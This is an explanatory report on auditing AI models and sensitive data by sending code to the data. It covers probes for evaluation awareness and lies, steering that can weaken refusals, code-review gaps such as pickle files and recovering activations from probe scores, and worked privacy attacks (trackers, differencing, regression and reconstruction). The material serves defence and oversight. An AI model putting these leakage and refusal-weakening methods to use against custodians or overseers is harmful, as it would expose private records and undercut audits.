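The same code can give very different results on different models, even when it computes a new steering vector inside each one. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) steered six models to perform 12 simple tasks. When the task was to name the broader category a word belongs to, such as "animal" for "dog", accuracy was 0.085 for a basic Llama model and 0.902 for a basic Gemma model. Steering worked best on tasks the model could already do unaided, so a failure may reflect the model's ability as much as how it represents the task.

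An auditor can also expect the wrong result when the proxy model is similar in size to the audited one. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tried to make models' written reasoning more faithful to what had influenced their answers. The effect was largest in Gemma-3 12B and absent in Qwen-3.5 9B.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes for evaluation awareness detect a stronger signal in larger models, with only minor differences among four families. A small proxy would therefore tend to understate the problem. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found that the layers where the signal is strongest also shifted with size in the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. Llama 3.2 did not fit the pattern, although the paper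 compared only two sizes of it. Code that always reads layer 20 because that layer worked in the proxy could easily miss the signal in the target model.

Learned features are even harder to carry over. Researchers often find them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a long list. Training it twice on the same model from different random starting points gives different lists. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared 96 such runs and found that the unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they covered much the same part of the model's activations.

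The differences affect explanations built from these features. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) studied attribution graphs, which show how features in one layer influence features in another. Features from one run could be combined to reconstruct 85% of another run's graph, by a measure based on the strength of its connections. When each graph kept only the features that its own run had selected, the figure fell to 47%. So an auditor cannot tell a custodian to watch feature 4,211 because it represented deception in a proxy, since that number may refer to something else even in a second autoencoder trained on the same model.

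The auditor can reuse her prompts, her labels and the code that saves activations and fits probes, but the code should choose the layer, compute the direction and set the threshold again inside the protected model. As a check, it should also include a task that should work. For example, in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, steering models to give the past tense of a verb succeeded at least 82% of the time in every model tested. If steering fails on this task in the protected model, the auditor should suspect her code before drawing conclusions about the model.

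She can prepare for subtler mistakes much as the trainee did with the London query. For example, she could train a public model to lie about one subject, then check that her code finds the lies and raises few false alarms on other subjects.

Unlike someone searching private documents, a model auditor supplies the inputs, so she can send prompts with known answers and measure her method's accuracy during the remote run. This is harder when the method is meant to detect lies, because a false reply may be an honest mistake and someone has to judge which it is. A submission with all these checks is much longer than a finished probe, and the custodian has to read every line before running it.

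## Approving and running submitted code

Few custodians have the resources to read every line of every program. Archives with many users rely instead on software that screens programs, or on a fixed list of functions that analysts may call. In OpenMined's PySyft, a person reads the submitted code. Its trial at two internet companies is the best-known example of auditing an algorithm by sending code to the data.

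### Screening programs automatically

LIS, a data archive in Luxembourg once called the Luxembourg Income Study, holds household surveys of income and wealth from dozens of countries. Researchers send programs to its LISSY system and, according to LIS, usually get results back within minutes. Human reviewers could not work that fast, so LISSY checks each program automatically before running it and checks the results afterwards.

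A command that prints individual records triggers an alert in LISSY. LIS says that a request for the frequencies of a continuous variable does too. If a table counts how many households have each exact income, most of the counts will be one, so the table amounts to a list of household incomes. LISSY holds suspicious jobs for review, and LIS warns that users who try to view individual records may lose their access.

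This kind of screening catches the commands its designers thought of. But an analyst can often get the same information with ordinary commands. She might select families with nine children in one small region and ask for their average income. If only one family qualifies, the average is that family's income, and only the check on the results can stop its release. Screening also produces false alarms, since a harmless table of ages can look like a forbidden one.

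The Institute for Employment Research (IAB), part of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, uses human reviewers only for results that researchers want to download or publish. Researchers who submit a job to its JoSuA system choose between two modes. In the first, software checks the results, and researchers can view them in a browser but not download them. In the second, a person checks the results, and researchers can then download and publish them. According to workshop slides from Germany's national research data infrastructure, NFDI (2022), about 85% of jobs use the first mode and 15% use the second.

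Eberle, Müller and Heining say in *A Modern Job Submission Application* that separating the two kinds of output makes the review faster. sdcTools' *Remote access issues*, part of a handbook on protecting statistical data, explains that researchers usually try several models before settling on one, and an agency that cannot tell which run will end up in the paper has to check them all. JoSuA avoids this by having the researcher tell the agency which run she wants to keep. The tradeoff is that IAB checks what she sees on screen more lightly and relies on her contract to stop her from passing it on. IAB also limits her to nine jobs a day in the first mode for each project directory.

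A program can also call other programs. Users of Stata, a statistics package, often rely on add-ons called ado-files, and a script can run hundreds of lines from an add-on with a single word. Screening only the script leaves those lines unchecked. IAB's *JoSuA manual* describes a separate data protection review for uploaded add-ons. Once IAB has accepted an add-on, the researcher can use it for the rest of her project.

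### Permitting only certain functions

Medical researchers use DataSHIELD to study patients in several institutions without pooling their records. It accepts individual commands rather than whole programs. The analyst types the commands in R on her own computer, and they call functions on a server at each institution. The servers run only functions that the custodian has installed and allowed. Some functions create something on the server, such as a new column, and return nothing. Others return a summary, but only if it passes built-in checks, such as a minimum number of patients in each table cell.

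Quite complicated analyses can work this way. To fit a regression across three hospitals, the analyst's computer sends the same trial coefficients to each. Each hospital calculates how its own patients' data would change them and returns a few totals. Her computer adds up the totals, updates the coefficients and sends them out again, repeating the cycle until they stop changing. The final coefficients match those she would have got from the pooled records.

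The custodian has to review each function only once, and nobody has to guess what an unfamiliar program will do. But two functions that are safe separately may not be safe together. Suppose the list lets an analyst create a column of her own and also calculate the covariance of two columns, which measures how far they vary together. She creates a column with a 1 for one patient and a 0 for everybody else. Its covariance with blood pressure is

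c = (x − m) / (n − 1)

where x is that patient's blood pressure, m is the average and n is the number of patients. The average and the number of patients are ordinary statistics that she can ask for, so she can work out x. Custodians therefore need to review combinations of functions, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the list.

### Reading each program

With PySyft, the custodian decides on each program separately. In OpenMined's tutorial, a company loads a log of replies from GPT-2, an early language model, onto a server along with a mock version. The auditor uses the mock log to write a function, sets the real log as its input and submits it as a request. A company employee reads the code, runs it on the real log and looks at the result. If the employee approves, PySyft stores the result on the server for the auditor to download.

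A careful reader can catch problems that no automated screen would, such as a program unrelated to the stated question or one that collects far more than the question requires. Checking the result before releasing it gives a second chance to catch a mistake.

Even the tutorial's short program is hard to understand by reading it. Its description says it measures both toxicity and attitudes towards demographic groups, but the code for the second measure is disabled. The toxicity scores come from a separate neural network trained to recognise hate speech, which the program loads with one line. A reader can't tell from that line how the network will score a given reply. By default, the function returns a score for every reply, where a reader might expect a single average.

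Code written in good faith can leak data through error messages. If a program tries to convert a column to numbers and finds a misplaced address there, Python stops with an error message that quotes the address. Tests on mock data may not reveal this problem. A dishonest auditor could cause such a leak deliberately, with an instruction that takes effect only when the program meets a value found in the real data. Computer scientists have known since the 1950s that no general method can predict everything a program will do from its text, so custodians also have to limit what a program can do, for example by blocking its internet access.

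### The Christchurch Call pilot

On 15 March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. A government report found that online content had played a part in radicalising him. Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's prime minister, and Emmanuel Macron, the French president, responded with the Christchurch Call, in which governments and technology companies promised to work to eliminate terrorist content online. They also promised to review algorithms that might lead users to it.

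Outside researchers could not easily study those algorithms without the companies' help. GPAI's *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* describes discussions with several companies about a pilot study, often mediated by governments. OpenMined was already working with Twitter to let outsiders reproduce the company's internal research, according to OpenMined's *Syft featured in Guide on PETs in Official Statistics*. In September 2022, New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft announced the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, with OpenMined providing the software.

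The first phase ended in November 2023. *OpenMined*, the organisation's case study on the UK government's website, lists PySyft servers at LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and at the French video platform Dailymotion. Four outside researchers sent queries to the servers. The first researcher gathered descriptive statistics from both platforms, which the other three used to plan their projects.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes one project at Dailymotion. The company uploaded a table linking each video's ID, title and tags to how strongly its algorithm recommended the video, and gave the researchers mock data to work with. The researchers proposed to study whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos, using a suggestiveness score for each one. They submitted their code with an explanation of the method,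 and Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

LinkedIn's table had about 70 million rows. According to OpenDP, a project that develops privacy software, each row recorded the post at the top of a user's feed in one session. LinkedIn required differentially private queries, which add random noise so that no one person's records change the results much. Its data managers also set a privacy budget, a limit on how much the results could reveal. OpenDP's account gives no figure for the budget, so it does not show how strong the protection was.

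The accounts also differ on how the budget worked. According to the *OpenMined* case study, PySyft enforced it automatically, but OpenMined's *Getting Started with Differential Privacy in PySyft* describes PySyft as having no built-in differential privacy. They may refer to different versions. OpenDP's account suggests that the researchers used its library to add the noise in their own code. If so, LinkedIn needed to check that they added enough. Too little noise would be easy to miss, because someone who opens LinkedIn every day could appear in hundreds of rows, and noise large enough to hide one row would not hide that person.

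The researchers also studied how LinkedIn distributes job postings across industries. According to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*, the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of its recommendations, while LinkedIn spread content more evenly. The comparison needs some caution because a video platform and a professional network offer very different things, and LinkedIn's table covered only the top post in each session.

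### What the pilot did not test

The researchers analysed records of the algorithms' recommendations. They did not examine the recommenders' weights or activations, or run the recommenders on inputs of their own. The pilot therefore tested code-to-data only on tables about people's behaviour. The reported findings also include little about terrorist content, which was the reason for the initiative.

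Records of recommendations cannot easily show what the algorithm itself contributed. *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2022) uses job advertising as its main example. If men see an advertisement more often than women, the algorithm may be biased, other advertisers may be paying more to reach women, or men may spend more time on the site. Similarly, Twitter's own study of political content found that the company's algorithm amplified the political right and left unequally, but could not establish why.

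Imana and colleagues propose letting auditors query the part of the algorithm that estimates how relevant an item is to each user. An auditor would submit a trial advertisement and a list of users whose sex or race she knows. The platform would calculate a relevance score for each user, add noise and return the scores, without revealing its code or weights. For one measure of fairness, the auditor would typically need about four times as many users to reach the same statistical confidence as without noise, and never more than 6.34 times as many. This would test the algorithm much more directly than the pilot did, although no platform had tried it when they wrote.

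The researchers also had to trust the companies not to fake or swap the data, a limitation OpenMined acknowledges for this kind of setup. Beers and Toner say future versions could stop a company from deleting awkward records or substituting a different model. They point out that in every deployment so far, the owner could refuse any question.

Despite these limits, the *OpenMined* case study concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight of AI systems. The pilot supports this fairly well for privacy, at least for questions that a table of recommendations can answer, but it is much weaker evidence about intellectual property. The noise that differential privacy adds to hide individual viewers barely changes facts about Dailymotion's business, such as the share of recommendations that goes to the most popular videos. Dailymotion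 therefore protected its secrets mainly by deciding which questions to answer.

Beers and Toner make a similar but more careful claim, that companies can no longer use these concerns as "conclusive excuses". They want laws that would require companies to cooperate with important research. One example is the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in the US, which would require social media companies to share internal information with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. According to the case study, the software, PySyft, was also not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. By 2025, the participants hoped to expand the project into a global research network, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025).

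### Reviewing code that works on activations

Code for a white-box audit can be very short. PyTorch, the software that most AI researchers use, lets an auditor attach a function called a hook to any layer of a model, and the function then runs whenever the layer does. This simplified example applies a lie-detecting probe:

```
scores = []

def read(layer, inputs, output):
    h = output[:, -1, :]
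    scores.append(h @ w)

model.layers[20].register_forward_hook(read)
```

For each prompt, the code applies the probe's weights, w, to layer 20's activations at the last word fragment and saves one score. To steer the model, the auditor would replace the two lines inside the function with `return output + alpha * v`, where v is the steering vector.

A competent reviewer could follow this code in a few minutes and check which layer it uses and whether it saves anything besides the scores. But w is a list of perhaps 5,000 numbers, and she cannot tell by looking at them whether they detect lies or something else. If all but one are zero, the "score" is just a raw activation. She would notice that pattern, but an auditor could submit many ordinary-looking lists and use algebra to recover the raw activations from the scores.

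The file containing the probe's numbers may also be a risk. Python programmers often save data in the pickle format, and loading a pickle file can run commands hidden inside it. A reviewer who reads the script but treats the probe as data would miss those commands. The developer could require a format that can hold only numbers.

Steering is harder to review because the important result is the text the model writes. A vector that weakens the model's refusals could make it produce dangerous instructions, and one meant for another purpose might make it repeat private training data. The reviewer can't predict either effect from the vector v, so she would have to run the program and read the replies.

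A developer could reduce the work by borrowing from the older systems. It could review a small set of functions once, for reading a layer, adding a vector or fitting a probe, and let auditors combine them within limits on what comes out. At two bytes per number, one score for each of 1,000 prompts takes up about two kilobytes, while 5,120 activations from one layer for each prompt take up about ten megabytes. A cap between these figures would allow the probe's scores but prevent bulk copying of activations, although a small result can still be sensitive. A person would review unusual programs, and all code would run on an isolated copy of the model with no internet connection.

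The people best qualified to read submitted code probably work for the developer, and they would learn from it what the auditor is looking for. According to Beers and Toner, OpenMined is developing a way for researchers to keep their code private. A developer that accepted this could no longer read the programs it ran, so it would have to rely on automatic limits and on checking the results to protect itself.

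## Checking results before they are released

Checking results before release gives a custodian a last chance to stop a leak, even if it has not read the code. Health services and statistical offices have settled rules for these checks, and most of the rules depend on counting the people or firms behind each number.

### What checkers look for

Small counts are the most common worry. If a table shows two people in a town with a rare disease, a neighbour who knows one of them may learn something new about that person, such as which drug they take. Custodians therefore set a threshold, the smallest number of people that a published figure may describe. The exact number is a convention. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* tells researchers to remove counts of seven or fewer, while HIC's *Introduction*, a guide from a health data service in Dundee, sets the minimum at five.

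Statistics about businesses raise a further problem, called dominance, because one large firm can account for most of a total. Suppose twelve firms in a county make glass. The largest has a turnover of £60 million, the next £30 million, and the other ten £4 million between them, so the published total is £94 million. Twelve firms would pass most thresholds, but the second-largest firm can subtract its own turnover from the total and estimate its rival's at £64 million, which is less than 7% too high.

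*A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) describes two tests that catch this. The p% rule requires the smaller firms' figures to add up to at least a set percentage of the largest firm's, which makes any estimate of the largest firm's figure less precise. The NK rule limits the share of the total that the largest N firms may contribute. The toolkit's defaults are a p% minimum of 10% and a combined share of less than 90% for the top two firms. The glassmakers fail both tests, at about 7% and 96%.

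The highest or lowest value in a group usually belongs to one person, so checkers normally refuse to release it. A figure of zero or 100% can also reveal too much. OpenSAFELY's example is a table showing that tests found THC, the active ingredient of cannabis, in every premature birth in one age group. The table exposes everyone in the group, however large it is. Preen and colleagues point out that other zeros are harmless, such as the number of cancers in a particular organ among people born without it.

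Regression coefficients are generally safe to release because each one combines many people's data. But a regression with almost as many coefficients as people can reproduce individual values, so Preen and colleagues' software requires at least ten more observations than coefficients.

The hardest leaks to spot come from combining results that are harmless on their own. If one study reports 88 patients aged 18 to 64 with a rare disorder, and another reports 89 aged 18 to 65, a reader can work out that exactly one patient is 65. To prevent this, HBS, which gives researchers access to health records in Northern Ireland, asks for a comparison of all the tables in an output (HBS, 2026). But this check can't cover tables that other researchers publish later.

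### Removing and rounding counts

Suppose the first study also counts older patients and records who had a flu vaccination. Under OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance*, the researcher removes every count of seven or fewer and rounds the rest, here to the nearest five. Each cell below shows the true count, then the published one.

| Age | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated | All |
|---|---|---|---|
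| 18–39 | 23 → 25 | 6 → removed | 29 → 30 |
| 40–64 | 41 → 40 | 18 → 20 | 59 → 60 |
| 65 and over | 64 → 65 | 12 → 10 | 76 → 75 |
| All | 128 → 130 | 36 → 35 | 164 → 165 |

Removing the 6 would not be enough to hide it, because a reader could subtract 23 from 29. Rounding to the nearest five changes the 29 to 30 and the 23 to 25. The 30 could stand for any number from 28 to 32, and the 25 for any number from 23 to 27, so the missing count could be anything from 1 to 9. The reader also knows that OpenSAFELY removes only counts up to seven, but that still leaves seven possibilities, from 1 to 7.

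OpenSAFELY's threshold used to be 5. Researchers removed counts up to 5 and rounded 6 and 7 down to 5, so a rounded count of 5 always stood for 6 or 7. The smallest rounded count is now 10, which can stand for any number from 8 to 12.

An exact percentage can reveal the counts that rounding is meant to hide. The true vaccination rate among the youngest patients is 23 out of 29, or 79.3%. If the researcher publishes that figure beside the rounded counts, a reader can try every pair of numbers that round to those counts and find that only 23 and 29 fit. She therefore has to calculate the rate from the rounded counts, which gives 83.3%. OpenSAFELY says rounding barely affects most of its results because it has so many patients, but an error of four percentage points could matter in a study of a rare disease.

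Rounding also protects the 65-year-old, since 88 and 89 both become 90. OpenSAFELY first recommended rounding only where checkers saw a particular risk, such as the same analysis being repeated at a later date. It extended the advice to all counts as more projects began to study overlapping groups of patients. Someone who can request enough overlapping tables may still recover the exact numbers.

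### From request to release at OpenSAFELY

A researcher who wants to take results out of OpenSAFELY must first check them herself. She views them in Airlock, a web application on the secure server, and selects the files she wants. As the Bennett Institute's *Introducing Airlock* (2025) explains, she must say why she needs them and what she has done to make them safe. Once she submits the request, she can't edit it unless the checkers send it back.

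Two checkers then review each file independently. OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* gives them three grades:

- **Approve:** the file is safe to release.
- **Approve subject to change:** OpenSAFELY releases this type of file, but the researcher has to fix something first, such as a small count.
- **Reject:** OpenSAFELY does not release this type of file.

According to OpenSAFELY's *Reviewing the release request*, checkers can only approve or reject each file in Airlock, and they return a request with comments if it needs changes. Airlock also prevents checkers from approving their own research. The Bennett Institute (2025) says the audit trail includes the changes checkers asked for and the researchers' replies.

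OpenSAFELY's *Permitted outputs policy* bars any result that could identify a doctor, a general practice, a network of practices or a local authority, regardless of how many patients the result covers.

OpenSAFELY's checkers are researchers who use the platform. The Bennett Institute's *The Opensafely Output Checking Service* describes a core team of a dozen, helped by colleagues at two other universities. Checkers take a course developed at the University of the West of England and then an exam, in which they review sample requests and answer an essay question.

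OpenSAFELY's output checking team received 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, according to the Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service*, and the monthly number rose from under ten to over 40. The median request contained five files. Of 75 requests that checkers timed, about 55% took less than ten minutes and 95% took less than half an hour. At that speed, having two people each read 40 requests a month would take around 15 to 20 hours in total.

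OpenSAFELY's guide to the review process gives the main causes of rejection. About 30% of rejections involve unrounded counts, and 20% involve small counts that the researcher failed to remove properly. Nearly half are about paperwork and formats. Requests that don't explain the results well enough account for 25%, and missing underlying data and unsupported file types account for about 10% each. The guide does not give an overall rejection rate.

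The format of a results file affects how easily it can be checked, because a file can contain more than it displays. OpenSAFELY discourages researchers from submitting web pages because they may include embedded code that is difficult to check. HBS accepts graphs only as flat files, without the underlying data embedded in them.

The US research data centres also check results before releasing them. Census Bureau staff review results from the bureau's data under rules set by its Disclosure Review Board, whereas OpenSAFELY's checkers are more like the researcher's colleagues. Dominance is also a bigger concern in the US centres, which hold many business records, than in a table of patients, where each person adds one to a count.

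### Fixed rules or trained judgement

Custodians disagree about whether thresholds should be hard limits. In a rules-based system, a count of six fails whatever it describes. The Bennett Institute's *‘Safe Outputs’ and Statistical Disclosure Control in OpenSAFELY* acknowledges that this approach lets researchers know in advance what will pass and that checkers don't need specialist training. Software can also apply fixed rules without human help, as DataSHIELD does.

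OpenSAFELY and most other secure environments in the UK use a principles-based system, which treats the rules as a starting point. A researcher can ask for an exception if she can show that a result is important and reveals nothing about anyone, and explain why it merits one. The zero count for cancers of an organ the patients don't have would be an easy case. The checker makes the final decision, so researchers and checkers both need training.

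In *Setting up output checking processes* (2024), Green, Kendal and colleagues argue that fixed rules save less work than they seem to. They say that all rules-based services allow informal exceptions, and so need trained staff anyway. Because these services don't set out the grounds for an exception, they may also treat researchers unequally. Green and colleagues' university helps train output checkers, so it has some stake in this, but an open procedure for exceptions does seem fairer than a hidden one.

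Relying on judgement makes reviews take longer, and Green and colleagues warn that checkers may be too cautious. A checker may be blamed for releasing a disclosive table, but few people will notice if she wrongly holds back a useful one.

### Software that checks while the researcher works

ACRO is a free program that runs the routine tests during the analysis. The researcher types her usual command for a table or regression with "acro" in front, and gets the result with a report on any problems. Preen and colleagues demonstrate it on a table of average grant income by year and type of grant. Seven of the 24 cells fail, six because they have too few contributors and one because of dominance.

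The researcher can have ACRO blank out those cells, redesign the table, or request an exception and give a reason. When ACRO blanks cells in a table with totals, it can also leave their values out of the totals, so that a reader cannot recover them by subtraction.

The wider SACRO project (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) added a viewer, built by OpenSAFELY, that shows checkers the problem cells in red. The software is meant to assist checkers, and a person still decides what to release. The software does not compare one table with another. Smith, Albashir and colleagues say in *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)* that nobody has a satisfactory way to automate that comparison.

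Five secure environments in the UK took part in the project. At one of them, Grampian Data Safe Haven, staff ran the software on results from past projects and compared its warnings with those of human checkers. They concluded that it was as accurate as a person. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because their account gives neither error rates nor the number of results tested. The staff also wanted the software to cover more of the methods that R users need.

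Smith and colleagues expected most UK environments to have the software by the end of 2025. Green and colleagues wrote in October 2024 that such tools were not yet in operation, and suggested using them to replace one of the two checkers for routine results.

### When the result is a trained model

A checker can read a table but not most machine-learning models. Researchers increasingly want to train a model on patients' records, perhaps to predict heart failure, and then take it out of the secure environment for use in hospitals. Some models contain patients' records. For example, a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting cases into categories, keeps some of the records it was trained on. A decision tree reaches a prediction through a series of questions about the patient, and under common default settings a prediction may be based on one person's record.

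Other models leak information through their answers. A model is often more confident about records it was trained on, so an attacker can use its confidence to guess whether a person was in the training data, which is called membership inference. If everyone in the training data had HIV, correctly guessing that someone was included reveals their diagnosis. *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data* adds that a dishonest researcher might deliberately hide records in a model, and that a trained model may itself count as personal data under data protection law.

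The GRAIMATTER project, led from the University of Dundee, addressed these risks and published its recommendations in the *GRAIMATTER Green Paper* (Jefferson, Liley and colleagues, 2022). Green and colleagues, who draw on that project, advise researchers to consult a machine-learning specialist at the secure environment early on about the type of model, how people will use it and what the researchers hope to take out. A model on a server that monitors and limits requests for predictions is less risky than a copy that anyone can query without limit.

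SACRO-ML, a set of tools that came out of GRAIMATTER and SACRO, checks models before and after training. Before training, it compares the researcher's settings with limits set by the secure environment. One such limit extends the existing threshold rule to models by requiring a minimum number of patients behind each of a decision tree's predictions.

After a model is trained, SACRO-ML runs attacks on it. One tests for membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. This test gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage by letting it learn from records already labelled as inside or outside that data. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) explains that custodians need a worst-case estimate because they cannot control which new attacks appear after release. The paper also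 objects to judging a model by its average risk, since a model may protect most patients well and still expose a few.

Another test removes one value from a patient's record, such as whether she smokes, and tries each possible answer to see which makes the model most confident. A good model of lung disease might help an attacker guess this about anyone, which is a finding about smoking and not a leak. The test therefore compares patients whose records trained the model with patients whose records did not:

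ARR = (share of training records guessed correctly) / (share of other records guessed correctly)

ARR stands for attribute risk ratio. If the attack works on 12% of training records and 4% of other records, the ratio is 3. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model reveals something specific to the patients in its training data.

The SACRO team had most success with models based on decision trees. Smith, Albashir and colleagues report that they could predict with high accuracy which of these models were unnecessarily risky. They also report that risk was only weakly related to how well a model performed, so a safer model need not perform much worse. The team had yet to extend this work to more complex models.

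No general standard for releasing a model exists yet. Green and colleagues say that specialists broadly agree on what is definitely safe or definitely unsafe, but that most models probably fall in between. Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues (2023) found in *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)* that few secure environments supported training models, partly because they lacked practical guidance on release. OpenSAFELY's *Policies for Researchers* allows only aggregated data with small counts removed to leave its COVID-19 service, so a model that contained patients' records would break the rules.

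### Checking the results of a model audit

Much of OpenSAFELY's procedure would suit a model audit. The auditor could explain what each file shows and why she needs it, ask for as little as possible and submit plain tables that a reviewer can read quickly. Two people could check each file, one of whom could come from outside the developer. A log of every refusal and requested change, with the auditor's replies, would help outsiders judge later whether the developer had used confidentiality as an excuse to remove unfavourable results.

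Secure environments already face a milder version of that problem. Green and colleagues say that some data suppliers ask to see results before release, and that government departments may be sensitive about the findings. They recommend finding out whether the supplier is worried about confidentiality or about the findings, and treating its view as advice if possible. They also tell checkers not to police the quality of the research. An auditor would want the same limits on a developer's reviewers.

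The case for using judgement instead of fixed rules is weaker in an audit, because the developer would usually be the one deciding what to release. Rules that both sides accept before the audit starts would make it harder for the developer to hold back an embarrassing result, but they would also make it harder to release a harmless but unusual one.

These thresholds do not carry over to audits of AI models. Averaging a layer's activations over 1,000 prompts hides the individual prompts, but these usually need no protection, and the auditor may have written them herself. The average still describes the model, and using more prompts makes it more precise. Rounding would remove some detail, but the checker cannot use a minimum number of people to decide how much rounding is enough.

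OpenSAFELY's ban on results about individual practices is a better precedent because it applies however many patients are involved. A developer could similarly ban certain kinds of result, such as raw activations. To decide which kinds to ban, it could follow SACRO-ML's approach and have its own staff try to reconstruct parts of the model from each kind of result.

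## How repeated questions defeat query servers

A query server answers statistical questions about data without showing the records. Software checks each answer, usually against a minimum count, and analysts can keep asking without waiting for a person to review the results. This makes query servers fast, but it also lets an analyst choose each new question based on the last answer.

Suppose a server holds the records of a medical practice and does not return counts below ten. An analyst knows that her neighbour is the practice's only patient aged 104. She asks how many patients have been diagnosed with depression, and the answer is 212. She then asks how many patients who are not 104 have the diagnosis, and the answer is 211. Both counts are far above the threshold, but the difference between them shows that her neighbour has been diagnosed with depression.

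This is called differencing. It can happen by accident when two research teams publish similar tables, but on a query server one person can use it deliberately against anyone she can describe precisely enough.

### Trackers

A server could block the second question because it singles out a group of one. But Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979) that refusing questions about small groups almost never keeps individual records confidential, as many designers in the 1970s had believed it would.

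Their example is an invented database of 12 university employees. The server refuses any question about fewer than two people or more than ten. Without the upper limit, an analyst could ask for the total salary of all 12 and then of everyone except her target. The target here is Dodd, the only female professor of computer science. The analyst asks for the total salary of all women, which is $90,000, and of all women who are not computer science professors, which is $75,000. The difference of $15,000 is Dodd's salary.

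The analyst needs a new pair of questions for each target. A general tracker avoids this by using one large group, here the men, to expose anybody in the database.

| Group | Total salary |
|---|---|
| Men | $104,000 |
| Women | $90,000 |
| Men, plus any female computer science professor | $119,000 |
| Women, plus any female computer science professor | $90,000 |

The first two rows count everyone once and add up to $194,000. The last two count Dodd twice and everyone else once, and add up to $209,000. The difference is again $15,000. In symbols, if T is the tracker, C is the forbidden group and q is the total for a group, then

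q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T)

The method works for counts and for any statistic built from sums. If the database has n records and the server refuses questions about fewer than k of them, or more than n − k, any group with between 2k and n − 2k members can serve as a tracker. With 10,000 patients and a minimum of ten, any group of 20 to 9,980 people qualifies, so "men" would almost certainly work.

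The server would have to set its minimum above a quarter of the database to rule out general trackers. Denning and colleagues also describe a double tracker, which uses two overlapping groups and can work until the minimum exceeds a third. To block both, the server would have to refuse every question about fewer than 3,334 of its 10,000 patients, which would make it useless for studying most diseases.

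The analyst still has to describe her target well enough to single them out, which is often easy. Denning and colleagues cite a medical database in which ten characteristics distinguished 98% of the records.

### Why richer analyses leak more

Counts and totals at least show which group they describe. A regression can isolate one person while appearing to use everybody's data.

The column of one 1 and many 0s that exposes a patient through a covariance works here too. Suppose a server fits regressions to the records of 10,000 patients and returns only the coefficients. The analyst marks her neighbour in such a column, D, and asks the server to predict blood pressure, y:

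y = a + bD

The best-fitting value of a is the average blood pressure of the other 9,999 patients. The best-fitting value of a + b is the neighbour's blood pressure, because she is the only patient with a 1. This regression would easily pass a rule that requires at least ten more observations than coefficients.

The server could forbid columns with a single 1, but an ordinary transformation can have nearly the same effect. For example, the analyst could replace each patient's age with

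x = 1 / (age − 103.999)

If ages are in whole years, x is 1,000 for the neighbour and between about −1 and 1 for everyone else. Her x is so extreme that the fitted line must pass almost exactly through her point, so a + 1,000b is very close to her blood pressure. Researchers often have good reasons to use reciprocals, logarithms and powers, so a server that banned them all would prevent a lot of honest work.

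Regressions can also leak information about many people at once. If an attacker already knows the columns used to make the prediction, each coefficient gives her one more equation about the secret column. A regression with 20 coefficients can therefore give her as much information as 20 separate totals. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) describes the general method of turning published results into a system of approximate equations and solving it for the secret values.

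### How much noise it takes

A server can add random noise to its answers to make them less exact. *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) examines how much noise is needed to protect privacy.

They treat a database as a list of n secret bits, d₁ to dₙ, where a 1 might mean that a patient has a disease. A question, q, picks out some of the patients, and the true answer is the number of 1s among them. The server reports an answer, a(q), that is wrong by at most E:

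|a(q) − Σ dᵢ| ≤ E, where the sum covers the patients in q

An attacker who asks enough questions can reconstruct all but a small fraction of the list if E becomes negligible compared with √n as the database grows, written E = o(√n). She asks about many random groups of patients, then uses linear programming, a standard method for solving large sets of constraints, to find a list that fits all the answers.

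A database of 10,000 patients, for which √n is 100, shows why this works. Suppose the server's answers are never wrong by more than 3, and the attacker is considering a guess that is wrong about 400 patients, half in each direction. In a random half of the database, the two kinds of mistake rarely cancel exactly, so the count based on the guess is typically about 10 away from the true count. If it is more than 6 away, as it is for about half of all random questions, the server's error can't explain the gap and the attacker can discard the guess. There are a huge number of equally bad guesses, so she needs several thousand questions to eliminate them all, but a computer can ask those quickly.

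Errors of up to 100 would be much harder to overcome. Even a guess that was wrong about every patient would typically miss a random group's count by only about 50, and the server's errors could hide that difference. But errors of up to 100 would also make a count of 40 patients meaningless.

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes a general principle that follows from such results: overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy. To protect privacy, a server must therefore limit the accuracy of its answers, the number of questions, or both.

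### TableBuilder

The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) lets people make their own tables from census records with TableBuilder, an online tool with a restricted menu of questions. TableBuilder has three main protections. It changes each count by a small random amount within a fixed range, shows very small counts as zero, and adds the same noise to the answers to any two questions that match exactly the same people. The third protection stops an analyst from asking the same question hundreds of times and averaging the answers to remove the noise.

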